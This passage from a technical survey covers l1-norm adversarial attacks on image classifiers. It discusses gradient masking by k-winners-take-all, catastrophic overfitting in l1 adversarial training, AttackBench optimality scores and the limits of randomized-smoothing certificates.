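Croce and Hein's twelfth classifier, the one with masked gradients, uses a defence that Xiao, Zhong and Zheng published in 2020. It replaces the usual ReLU units with a rule called k-winners-take-all: in each layer, the k units with the largest values keep them, and all others become zero. (This k has nothing to do with the update size of an attack.)

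Suppose a layer has two units with values 0.90 and 0.88, and the next layer computes a score of 2 × the first minus 2 × the second. A small change to the image swaps the two values.

| Rule | Score before | Score after | Change that the gradient predicts | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| One winner takes all | 1.80 | −1.80 | −0.04 | −3.60 |

With ReLU units, both values pass through, and the gradient predicts the change exactly. With one winner, the second unit contributes nothing before the change, so it does not affect the gradient. The score then jumps when the second unit overtakes the first. A real network has thousands of such units in many layers, so tiny changes to the image can cause many jumps. The gradient gives the correct slope up to the first jump and is of little use beyond it.

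Without an attack, the classifier's accuracy is 79.4%. At radius 12, targeted FAB lowers this only to 78.9%. Its linear approximation of the decision boundary holds only over a very short distance for this classifier. A single run of l1-APGD lowers accuracy to 41.4%. It probably does better because its long steps carry it across many jumps and it keeps the best point it reaches, as a random search would. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy to 20.2%, and the full ensemble lowers it to 16.9%.

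The next table shows the results of several attacks on this classifier with small and large amounts of computation. For l1-APGD, the large amount is the ten runs it uses in l1-AutoAttack.

| Attack | Small, ε = 12 | Large, ε = 12 | Large, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 74.5 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| B&B | 72.6 | 59.3 | 60.6 |
| EAD | 44.9 | 34.4 | 41.2 |
| l1-APGD | 41.4 | 27.2 | 33.8 |
| SLIDE | 33.3 | 22.5 | 30.7 |

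Testing the defence only with ALMA, a strong attack on many other classifiers, would have given an l1 robust accuracy of 75%, more than four times its accuracy against the ensemble.

### Signs of a failing attack

This classifier and the published tables give concrete examples of the symptoms that Athalye and colleagues described, and of a few others:

- *A black-box attack beats the white-box ones.* Besides Square Attack's result above, Maini and colleagues found this on an l∞-trained classifier of handwritten digits. At an l1 radius of 10, their PGD left 61.8% and Pointwise Attack left 5.3%.
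- *Accuracy stays flat as the radius grows.* B&B left the k-winners-take-all classifier with 60.6% at radius 8 and 59.3% at radius 12. On the l2-trained classifier of Rice and colleagues, the same attack went from 44.3% to 24.2%. The drop of 1.9 points in the results of Kim and colleagues is another example.
- *Restarts keep helping.* Five runs of l1-APGD with the cross-entropy loss, instead of one, lowered the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all classifier by 9.2 points. On the other 11 classifiers, the gain was between 0.5 and 3.2 points.
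- *More iterations do not help.* ALMA did slightly worse with 1,000 iterations than with 100, although it left most of the images unbroken.
- *An undefended classifier survives.* Kim and colleagues' PGD left a normally trained network with 28.47% at radius 7.84. Madaan and colleagues' attacks left theirs with 0.0% at the same radius.

The last test takes little compute and can expose a faulty attack before anyone applies it to a defence. Flat accuracy needs careful interpretation, because accuracy that is already close to zero cannot fall much further.

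An attack that needs restarts may be unreliable even where gradients are informative. Maini and colleagues found that up to ten restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points across their models, and they recommended restarts for this reason. The drop is also evidence that a single run of their attacks was unreliable.

A paper that reports only one l1 result, from one attack at one radius, cannot show any of these symptoms. Xu and Yang reported their l1 test this way, so a reader could judge it only by comparing it with other papers.

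*Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that automates some of the screening before the main evaluation. It compares white-box and black-box results and flags discrepancies above 0.15. If that means 15 percentage points of accuracy, the tool would flag k-winners-take-all after a single run of l1-APGD, when Square Attack is 21.2 points ahead, but not after five runs, when the lead is 12.0 points. Any lead larger than random variation deserves an explanation, so a fixed threshold is more useful for detecting problems than for ruling them out.

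The tool's l1 evaluation is weak because it uses only EAD. Its developers tried the tool on l∞-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. On four unmasked classifiers of that kind, accuracy at radius 8 was 8.6 to 16.7 percentage points higher under Croce and Hein's long EAD runs than under l1-AutoAttack.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

A fixed ensemble of attacks can expose a weak defence only if at least one of the attacks still works against it. The first three attacks in l1-AutoAttack need useful gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs scores that rise and fall with the true ones. A defence that combined k-winners-take-all with the distorted scores of Fu and colleagues might make all four fail, even though adversarial images would still exist.

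In such a case, the evaluator has to study how the defence works and design an attack for it. If the defence distorts the scores, the evaluator can use the original logits instead. For k-winners-take-all, the evaluator can estimate an average slope from the scores at many random points around the image, which reduces the effect of single jumps. If a defence includes a processing step with no usable derivative, the evaluator can substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

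An attacker may change anything about the classifier during the search, as long as the final image is within the allowed set and fools the original classifier. This keeps an adapted attack fair, because a poor approximation can only weaken the attack.

The same reasoning applies to the 16.9% robust accuracy of k-winners-take-all under l1-AutoAttack. None of its attacks takes the jumps into account, and Croce and Hein did not try one that does. The figure refutes a claim of high robustness, but the true robust accuracy may be much lower.

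An evaluator can use the warning signs to help decide when this extra work is necessary. An adversarially trained network with no unusual components rarely needs it if the attacks agree and the accuracy falls steadily as the radius grows. A defence that adds a new activation function, random noise or a filter in front of the network needs it even if the ensemble's results look normal.

### l1 figures since 2021

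Croce and Hein's own classifier is the most robust in their 2021 tests. l1-AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 60.3% at radius 12 and 70.6% at radius 8, but the five older attacks together are slightly stronger at radius 12, reducing it to 59.7%.

Recent work tends to train for several norms at once and emphasise combined figures, so it is hard to tell whether a later classifier has beaten this. An l1 radius of 12 is still in use. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trains CIFAR-10 classifiers with ten steps of APGD at that radius. *S2O* (2026) adds a new regulariser to an existing multi-norm training method and evaluates the result with AutoAttack under l1, l2 and l∞. It reports the best union accuracy so far, meaning the share of images still classified correctly under the attacks in all three norms, for two sets of radii. Both sets have an l1 radius of 12 but differ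 in the l∞ radius (2/255 or 8/255) and the l2 radius (0.5 or 1.5).

Union accuracy is a lower bound on l1 robust accuracy measured with the same attacks. If l∞ is the hardest of the three norms, l1 robust accuracy can be far above that bound.

Averages are even less informative, because methods with similar averages can differ in l1 robustness. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compares six methods of training against several attacks on CIFAR-10, and all six average between 52.9% and 54.0% over the norm-based attacks. Two of the training methods that Madaan and colleagues compared average 53.7% and 53.6% over the three norms, but their l1 figures at radius 7.84 are 61.3% and 54.3%.

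Higher l1 figures than Croce and Hein's have been published, but under different conditions. Madaan and colleagues reached 73.8% robust accuracy at radius 7.84, training with extra unlabelled images and testing with the same older attacks as before. Their classifier trained without the extra images had 65.4% robust accuracy under those attacks, but 60.6% under l1-AutoAttack at the slightly larger radius of 8. A similar drop would lower 73.8% to about 69%, just below the 70.6% of Croce and Hein's classifier.

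The same paper lists 80.7% for a classifier trained only against l1 attacks. Random black and white pixels did more damage to this classifier than SLIDE, which left its accuracy at 93.9%. This is one of the clearest warning signs that the 80.7% may be unreliable. The safest reference point for l1 robustness at radius 12 is therefore 60.3%, although it dates from 2021 and newer classifiers may have passed it.

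## Adversarial training that resists only the attack used in training

Croce and Hein trained that classifier adversarially, with ten steps of l1-APGD as the attack. Several earlier attempts to train CIFAR-10 classifiers against l1 attacks alone had failed because the classifiers resisted the attack used in training but other attacks broke them easily.

### An attack inside every training step

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point of the allowed set around each image:

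minimise over θ the sum, over all training images x_i, of max_{z ∈ S_i} L(f_θ(z), y_i).

Here S_i is the allowed set around x_i. Each training iteration takes a batch of images and has two parts:

1. *Inner attack.* Keep the weights fixed and run an attack on every image to find a point z_i with a high loss.
2. *Outer update.* Keep the points z_i fixed and change the weights slightly to lower the loss there.

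Danskin's theorem justifies treating z_i as fixed in the second part. Under the theorem, the gradient of a maximum with respect to the weights equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Maini and colleagues note that the theorem does not strictly apply here because the attack does not find the exact maximum.

The loss that the inner attack finds is a lower bound on the worst loss in S_i. Suppose that two perturbations fool the classifier on some image, with losses of 2.0 and 1.8, and that the attack can find only the first. Training may reduce the first loss to 0.2 while the second stays at 1.8. The measured loss is then low, but the classifier is still not robust on this image. The training procedure cannot distinguish a classifier that has become robust from one whose gradients no longer lead this attack to harmful changes, because the measured loss can fall in both cases.

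A stronger attack would reduce this risk, but it has to run on every batch, so researchers keep the inner attack short.

### Less than 8% after training against l1 alone

Maini and colleagues trained classifiers against their own l1 version of PGD, with 50 steps per image. They tested each classifier on 1,000 images, with ten restarts per attack. The table gives robust accuracy as a percentage.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, radius 12 | Handwritten digits, radius 10 |
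|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 99.3 |
| Their l1-PGD | 69.1 | 74.6 |
| Random black and white pixels | 35.5 | 97.7 |
| Pointwise Attack | 8.4 | 89.1 |
| All three together | 7.9 | 70.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack used in training succeeded on only about 4% of the images, but Pointwise Attack succeeded on most of the rest. The same group's classifier trained against l2 attacks did far better at this l1 radius, with 46.6% robust accuracy. L1 training worked on digits, so training with PGD under l1 does not always fail this way.

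An l∞ test of the CIFAR-10 classifier also suggests masked gradients. At a radius of 0.03, a single gradient step reduced accuracy to 12.7%, while the group's own 100-step l∞ version of PGD, which should have been the stronger attack, reduced it only to 29.8%.

Croce and Hein cite a similar case from 2020, in which Liu, Tang and colleagues trained a classifier against l1-PGD. Its robust accuracy under the B&B attack was less than half its robust accuracy under PGD.

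### The collapse under SLIDE

Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 classifier at radius 12 with ten steps of SLIDE, which changed the usual 1% of coordinates in each step. During training, they measured the classifier's robust accuracy against both SLIDE and 100 steps of l1-APGD. At first it resisted both attacks. Around iteration 4,000, its accuracy against l1-APGD dropped to nearly zero, while its accuracy against SLIDE remained high.

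This is called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against the stronger attack collapses on both training and test images, whereas ordinary overfitting produces a gap between the two. Wong, Rice and Kolter described it in 2020 for l∞ training with a single gradient step, but under l1 it occurred even with ten steps.

The collapsed classifier also differs from the k-winners-take-all classifier, against which a gradient-free search worked best. On the collapsed classifier, l1-APGD, another gradient attack, found adversarial changes for nearly every image, so the gradients were still useful to a better attack.

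Croce and Hein tried two other inner attacks, also with ten steps:

| Inner attack | Coordinates changed per step | Robust accuracy at radius 12 |
|---|---|---|
| SLIDE | 31 (1%) | near 0% |
| SLIDE | 154 (5%) | about 50% |
| l1-APGD | 154 at first, then adjusted | 59.7% |

The 59.7% is the result against five other attacks combined. Croce and Hein attribute the lower figure for SLIDE at 5% to a weaker inner attack. This agrees with their finding that SLIDE usually weakens when it changes more than 1% of the coordinates.

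The classifier trained with l1-APGD shows no sign of a hidden collapse in accuracy. None of the five SLIDE settings reduces its accuracy below 64.4%, and its accuracy falls steadily as the radius grows, to 50.6% at radius 16 under a single run of l1-APGD.

### One update size, or only small ones?

Croce and Hein had no final explanation for the collapse and left a proper investigation to future work. They suggested that because SLIDE uses a fixed k, its perturbations all change a similar number of coordinates, so training never covers the rest of the allowed set. l1-APGD adjusts k for each image, which makes its perturbations more varied, and it also finds higher losses.

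The results do not fully fit the hypothesis, because training with SLIDE at 5% did not collapse even though it also uses a single update size. l1-APGD starts from the same 5% during training, so its wide early steps may matter as much as the later adjustments.

The two earlier groups had already varied the update size. Maini and colleagues updated a random number of coordinates, between 5 and 20, partly to reduce gradient masking, but their CIFAR-10 classifier still failed. Tramèr and Boneh used a much wider range, equivalent to 15 to 614 coordinates on CIFAR-10, and 20 steps. Their classifier trained only against l1 kept 66.2% accuracy at radius 7.84 under PGD, EAD and Pointwise Attack. The smaller radius and a larger network may have helped. They do not mention restarts in that test.

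In these five CIFAR-10 cases, training succeeded when the inner attack made some wide updates and failed when all its updates were narrow. This suggests that the failures came more from a lack of dense perturbations than from a lack of variety.

### Perturbations that SLIDE misses

Jiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They found that l1 training is more prone to catastrophic overfitting than l2 or l∞ training, and they traced the problem to coordinate descent, which changes only the k coordinates with the largest gradients. This strongly biases the attack towards sparse perturbations, so a classifier can overfit to them and become vulnerable to denser ones.

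Ten SLIDE steps that start from the original image and change 31 coordinates each can change at most 310 of its 3,072 coordinates. In practice they change fewer, because successive steps often choose the same coordinates and the projection returns some to their original values. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) reports that l1-AutoAttack can find non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE misses. This would explain why accuracy against SLIDE can stay high after the classifier has lost its robustness.

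The capped attacks of Shirian and colleagues show that successful l1 perturbations can be dense. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-100 network, with a budget of 4, l1-APGD succeeded on 97.4% of images without a cap and on 98.3% with each coordinate's change capped at 2/255. Using the whole budget under that cap requires changing at least 510 coordinates, which is more than SLIDE can change in ten steps. The network had not been through a collapse, so this shows only that effective dense perturbations can exist within an l1 budget.

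Pointwise Attack, which was designed to change few coordinates, broke the CIFAR-10 classifier of Maini and colleagues, so the density of perturbations does not explain every failure. The classifier may have been weak against dense perturbations too, but it clearly had not learned to resist all sparse ones.

### A single step that follows the whole gradient

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, Fast-EG-l1, replaces coordinate descent with the kind of step used for l2 attacks. It changes every coordinate in proportion to its gradient and then projects the perturbation δ onto an l1 ball:

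δ ← the point nearest to δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂ with l1 norm at most ε_train.

The inner attack takes only one step, of length α = √ε. The training radius ε_train is 2ε, where ε is the radius used to test the classifier.

This example uses the gradient (4, 2, 1, 1) from the first section, with a test radius and a step length of 1, and ignores the limits on pixel values. The last column gives the effective support, which measures how widely a perturbation spreads.

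| Inner step | Training radius | Perturbation | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top coordinate only | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.0 |
| Top two coordinates | 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 2.0 |
| Whole gradient | 1 | (0.68, 0.25, 0.04, 0.04) | 1.9 |
| Whole gradient | 2 | (0.85, 0.43, 0.21, 0.21) | 2.9 |

The step along the whole gradient has an l1 length of 1.71. At a training radius of 1, the projection shrinks every change by 0.18, which nearly removes the two smallest. At a radius of 2 it shrinks nothing, so the larger training radius keeps the perturbation dense as well as making it bigger.

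On CIFAR-10 at radius 12, Fast-EG-l1 gave a robust accuracy of 50.3% under AutoAttack after 0.67 hours of training. Training with l1-APGD gave 55.8% but took 2.58 hours. The six other low-compute methods in the comparison gave 31.8% to 48.4%. On CIFAR-100 at radius 6, Fast-EG-l1 reached 38.0%, which again beat these six but was below the 42.2% of l1-APGD. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Fast-EG-l1 reached 46.7% at radius 72. The next-best method, NuAT, reached 45.8% and took about a third longer to train.

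So the remedy reduces the computation needed for l1 training, but training with l1-APGD still produces more robust classifiers. The 55.8% is below the 60.3% of Croce and Hein's classifier, which suggests that other training details change the result by several points.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the training radius of Fast-EG-l1 on CIFAR-10, keeping the test radius at 12:

| Training radius | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy |
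|---|---|---|
| 12 | 69.7% | 38.2% |
| 18 | 78.4% | 48.9% |
| 24 | 76.1% | 50.3% |
| 30 | 72.8% | 49.6% |
| 36 | 70.1% | 48.1% |

At a training radius of 12, the method did worse than three of the six low-compute alternatives. Raising the radius to 24 added 12 points, so dropping coordinate descent alone was not enough. A larger radius makes the inner attack stronger and its perturbations denser, and these results don't show how much each change contributed to the gain.

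### Whether the explanation has held

The later work has neither overturned nor independently tested the idea that classifiers overfit to sparse perturbations. Zhong and colleagues repeat it as the explanation for l1, but Chen Liu is an author of both their paper and the earlier one. Their own experiments concern l0 training, which limits the number of changed pixels.

Catastrophic overfitting also happens under l0, where a lack of dense perturbations cannot be the cause because every allowed perturbation is sparse. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations* (2025), Zhong and colleagues attribute it to the one-step attack perturbing the wrong locations. They also report that existing fast training methods for other norms, including l1, do not properly solve the l0 problem. Catastrophic overfitting can therefore have different causes, and poorly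 chosen locations might contribute to it under l1 as well.

Newer work gives some support to Croce and Hein's original idea that too little variety is harmful. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) studied training with single-step attacks in *SORA* and found that fixed perturbation sizes and directions make catastrophic overfitting worse. Varying the perturbations improved robustness across several datasets and network designs. The parallel with the SLIDE collapse is loose, because that collapse happened with ten steps, and "size" in *SORA* means the magnitude of the perturbation, not the number of coordinates changed.

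An experiment could separate the two explanations by training one classifier with a fixed, dense update and another with updates that vary but stay sparse, using the same projection, radius and number of steps. If density is the cause, only the second classifier should collapse. Existing results tend to support the density explanation, but they come from groups that used different networks, radii and attacks.

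## How close the attacks come to the smallest possible perturbation

Robust accuracy at radius 12 depends only on whether an attack can make the classifier mislabel each image with a change of size 12 or less. An attack that finds a change of 11.9 succeeds even if a change of 2 would have worked, and an image that needs a change of 12.1 counts the same as one that needs 40. Judging how close an attack comes to the smallest change requires measuring robust accuracy at many radii.

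### One radius can give the wrong order

A robustness curve shows a classifier's robust accuracy at every radius. Scionis and colleagues drew these curves for 20 CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classifiers and found that some cross. At the customary l2 radius of 0.5, a classifier that Maini and colleagues trained against l1, l2 and l∞ attacks keeps 58.9% accuracy, while one with l∞ training keeps 70.3%. At larger radii the order reverses, and the first classifier has slightly more area under its curve.

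The same thing happens under l1. At radius 12, Addepalli's classifier has 15.4% robust accuracy and Rebuffi's has 15.0%, but the area under Rebuffi's curve is about 4% larger, so the two curves must cross. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 classifiers under l2 at ten different radii, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places.

Like FAB, any minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest harmful change it finds for image x, or zero if the classifier is already wrong. Then

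ρ(ε) = the share of images with d(x) > ε.

The area under this curve is the average of d(x), because an image with d(x) = 9 counts towards the curve only from radius 0 to 9.

### Equal budgets and a common reference

Cinà and colleagues scored their 102 attack implementations with AttackBench, which compares attacks over whole curves. The implementations cover 20 gradient-based attacks, and 21 of the implementations are for l1. All of them ran on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, and a smaller selection ran on four ImageNet classifiers. (They give a total of 815 experiments, but their own breakdown adds up to 650.)

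AttackBench allows each attack 2,000 queries per image and counts them with a wrapper around the classifier. Once an attack has used them up, the wrapper returns the correct class and a zero gradient, so the attack can keep running but makes no more progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation from the run, because some implementations return their last image instead of their best.

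A fixed-budget attack tests one radius per run, so it has to divide its 2,000 queries among several runs. Under l1, AttackBench starts at radius 10, doubles the radius after a failure and halves it after a success. Once one radius has failed and another has succeeded, it bisects the interval between them. With ten radii to try, each run gets about 200 queries, enough for 100 iterations of l1-APGD.

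The reference for each image is the smallest change that any of the implementations found. The reference curve reaches zero at a radius ε₀, which is the largest of these smallest changes. If A is the area under an attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the reference curve, then

optimality = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A*).

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy without an attack. The AttackBench paper prints ρ(ε₀) instead, but Scionis and colleagues print the correct ρ(0). An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial examples should score zero.

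Suppose a classifier gets four images right, and two attacks find changes of these sizes:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | 12 |

The reference curve ends at ε₀ = 12, so any larger change counts as 12. The areas are the column averages, which are 7.5 for the reference, (3 + 6 + 10 + 12) / 4 = 7.75 for attack A, and (4 + 5 + 12 + 12) / 4 = 8.25 for attack B. Attack A scores (12 − 7.75) / (12 − 7.5), or 94%, and attack B scores 83%. Attack A's poor result on the fourth image does not lower its score, because the curve stops at 12.

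A few very robust images can push every attack's score towards 100%, so a score of 94% does not mean that the attack's changes are 6% too large. If the fourth image were so robust that both attacks needed a change of 36, the scores would rise to 99% and 94%, with no improvement on the other three images.

### The l1 ranking and its leader

The table gives the average optimality under l1, in per cent. Those marked "about" are averages of the published scores for single classifiers.

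| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PDPGD | 93.2 | 97.3 |
| l1-APGD | 90.9 | 98.0 |
| FMN | about 90 | not in the top five |
| APGD, targeted | 85.4 | 94.8 |
| ALMA | about 70 | 92.5 |
| FAB, original code | about 68 | not in the top five |

PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack from Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*. It treats the search as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation r to reduce a weighted sum of its l1 norm and a loss that falls as the image nears misclassification. The other player sets the weights. Each iteration has four steps:

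1. Move r in the direction that lowers the loss.
2. Shrink every entry of r towards zero by the same amount t, and set entries smaller than t to zero.
3. Clip the image to the box.
4. If the classifier is still right, put more weight on the loss. If it is wrong, put more weight on the norm, which makes t larger.

The second step is called soft-thresholding. With t = 0.1, it turns (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0.05) into (0.4, −0.2, 0, 0). Projection onto an l1 ball also shrinks every change by the same amount, but it chooses that amount to meet a fixed budget. PDPGD has no fixed budget, so clipping does not leave part of one unused, which is what weakened the older versions of PGD. PDPGD balances loss against size separately for each coordinate, so clipping one coordinate to its limit does not reduce the change available to the others.

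PDPGD was also the more consistent of the two leading attacks, scoring 90% to 97% on the five CIFAR-10 classifiers, compared with 83% to 97% for l1-APGD. On ImageNet it came second by less than a point and took about a third of the time. l1-APGD did well given that it had to split its queries among ten radii.

These rankings apply to particular code with default settings. B&B usually came second to l1-APGD in Croce and Hein's tests, but here it succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images and finished among the worst. The ART library's version of l1-APGD, which scored only 26%, makes five random starts instead of one, and these use up the queries before the search reaches small radii.

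### FAB under the same budget

AttackBench tested three implementations of FAB under l1 on CIFAR-10. Their optimality varied much more between classifiers than that of PDPGD or l1-APGD.

| Classifier | PDPGD | l1-APGD | FAB, original | FAB, Adversarial Library | FAB, Torchattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 96 | 96 | 83 | 83 | 61 |
| Certified training | 91 | 83 | 71 | 74 | 54 |
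| Confidence-calibrated training | 93 | 89 | 89 | 90 | 60 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 97 | 97 | 85 | 88 | 59 |
| k-winners-take-all | 90 | 91 | 10 | 2 | 54 |

FAB matched l1-APGD on one classifier and trailed it by 9 to 13 points on three others. The limit on forward and backward passes explains part of this gap. On the normally trained classifier, the Adversarial Library version of FAB made 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes. That is consistent with two forward and nine backward passes per iteration, or about 180 iterations, while PDPGD ran almost 1,000 iterations. Targeted FAB needs far fewer passes per iteration, but AttackBench ran only the standard form.

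The original code and the Adversarial Library version nearly agree, except on k-winners-take-all, where both perform very poorly. Torchattacks' much higher score there is probably an error. The Torchattacks version's success rates, between 5% and 61%, are about the same as the classifiers' error rates without any attack, so it apparently caused no misclassifications of its own and should have scored close to zero. Under l2, the same benchmark gives 56% to 71% to a version of APGD that stopped after a single forward pass, so the benchmark's scores for failed runs look unreliable.

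### Dividing queries among several attacks

No single attack reached 100% in AttackBench, so a combination should come closer to the reference. Scionis and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of queries among attacks. Their method starts with no attacks. At each step it considers every possible increase in one attack's budget, in units of 100 queries, and chooses the one that adds the most optimality per extra query. This greedy method never reverses an earlier choice, so it may miss the best division.

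For l1 it could choose from PDPGD, FMN, ALMA and APGD_min, a minimum-norm version of l1-APGD that Scionis and colleagues built themselves. APGD_min keeps the exact projection and the adaptive update size. It also adjusts the radius for each image, shrinking it after a success and enlarging it after a failure, so it doesn't need a separate run for each radius. FAB and Square Attack were not among the candidates. The method divided the queries like this, restarts included:

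| Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD_min, cross-entropy | 1,900 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| APGD_min, DLR | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| PDPGD | 800 | 1,700 | 2,700 |
| FMN | 300 | 300 | 300 |

APGD_min accounts for about three quarters of the queries at every level, and ALMA accounts for none. Since APGD_min derives directly from l1-APGD, this agrees with Croce and Hein's finding that l1-APGD is usually the strongest single attack.

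Scionis and colleagues made these choices using 17 classifiers and tested them on 13 others. The ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's l1 optimality on 8 of the 13 with 4,000 queries. With 12,000, it beat AutoAttack on 12 and tied exactly on one. Its l1 optimality averaged 98.9%, against 97.8% for AutoAttack, and its largest lead was 2.1 points.

Part of that lead may come from how they estimated AutoAttack's curve, which was by running the attack at ten radii and joining the results with straight lines. Where the real curve falls steeply and then levels off, it lies below those lines, so AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

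At its usual l1 radii (12 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNet in these tests), AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy more than the 4,000-query ensemble on 11 of the 13 classifiers, while averaging at most 3,682 queries per image. With 12,000 queries, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on ten classifiers, and its robust accuracy averaged 0.6 points lower over all 13. AutoAttack therefore needs fewer queries for a good estimate at one radius, but the ensemble is better for drawing a whole curve of robust accuracy against radius.

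### A better attack changes every score

The reference is only the best result so far, and the true minimum may be much smaller. If a new attack found changes of 2, 3, 5 and 9 for the four images in the earlier example, the reference curve would end at 9, and attack A's score would drop from 94% to 53% even though its own results were unchanged. Attack B, previously 11 points behind, would also score 53%. Cinà and colleagues update the reference in this way on AttackBench's public leaderboard when someone adds a new attack.

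Both references also rely only on gradient-based attacks, so they can miss smaller perturbations that other attacks would find. On k-winners-take-all, PDPGD and l1-APGD score about 90% against the best gradient-based result. In Croce and Hein's tests of that defence, however, Square Attack broke many images that ten runs of l1-APGD had missed. The reference there is probably well above the true minimum for many images, so the 90% scores probably overstate how close the two attacks come to it. Cinà and colleagues leave gradient-free attacks to future work, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles do not faithfully test defences that mask gradients.

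This uncertainty also affects comparisons between defences. Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new classifier with 4,000 queries first, and rejecting it if its curve lies below the 12,000-query curve of an established one. More queries can't raise the new classifier's curve, so it would stay below the established classifier's measured curve. But that measured curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it further. The test therefore compares the classifiers only against the attacks used, and doesn't establish which is more robust.

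### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest harmful change. If an attack finds a harmful change of size 9 and a certificate rules out any smaller than 1.6, the true minimum lies between 1.6 and 9. Randomized smoothing, a widely used way to obtain certificates, turns a network into a smoothed classifier. This classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network predicts most often.

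For l1, the noise can be a separate random number between −c and c for each coordinate. Suppose the network chooses the top class for a share p of the noisy copies, and an attacker then shifts the image by δ. In one coordinate, the old and new noise ranges are both 2c wide, and a share |δ_i| / 2c of each lies outside the other. Over all coordinates, at most a share ‖δ‖₁ / 2c of the noisy copies can therefore fall outside the region that the two images have in common. The top class loses at most that share and keeps its majority as long as

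‖δ‖₁ < c · (2p − 1).

With c = 2 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 1.6. A radius of 12 would need a c of at least 12 even if the network never made a mistake, and noise of that size would obscure colour values, which only run from 0 to 1. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows more generally that methods using only the class probabilities under noise cannot certify useful accuracy beyond an l1 radius of constant order, however many coordinates the image has.

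The most recent l1 figures come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a percentage. The first two rows use the 2020 method with uniform noise, and the third uses the new method, LBS, on a network trained without noise.

| l1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
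| Uniform noise, network trained with noise | 69.8 | 59.4 | 50.3 | 43.7 | 31.9 | 29.2 |
| Uniform noise, network trained without noise | 10.2 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| LBS | 86.1 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 81.0 |

The LBS row is not a guarantee under l1, though it would be a huge advance if it were. Ordinary smoothing runs the network on tens of thousands of noisy copies of an image, so its certificates hold with a known, high probability. LBS runs the network once, approximates its response to noise with a straight-line extrapolation, and draws its samples from a simple distribution fitted to the result. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory directly supports only l2 certificates.

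The second row also casts doubt on the approximation. When a network trained without noise receives real noisy images, its certified accuracy is about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. LBS credits such a network with more than 80%. (Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so the small increases in the second row must be errors or come from separate runs.)

The first row is therefore the safer guide, though it is not the best certificate known. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) proposes a later certificate that doesn't depend on random sampling.

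At radius 3, the uniform-noise method certifies 29.2% of images. Croce and Hein's l1-trained classifier had 70.6% robust accuracy under l1-AutoAttack at radius 8, and its accuracy at radius 3 should be at least as high because a smaller radius makes the attack harder. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack at radius 3 is therefore at least 41 points. Some of that gap may be a real difference in robustness, because the two figures come from different classifiers. The rest comes from certificates that fail to cover some robust images and attacks that miss some adversarial perturbations. Neither certification paper reports figures at radius 12, where most l1 attacks are compared.
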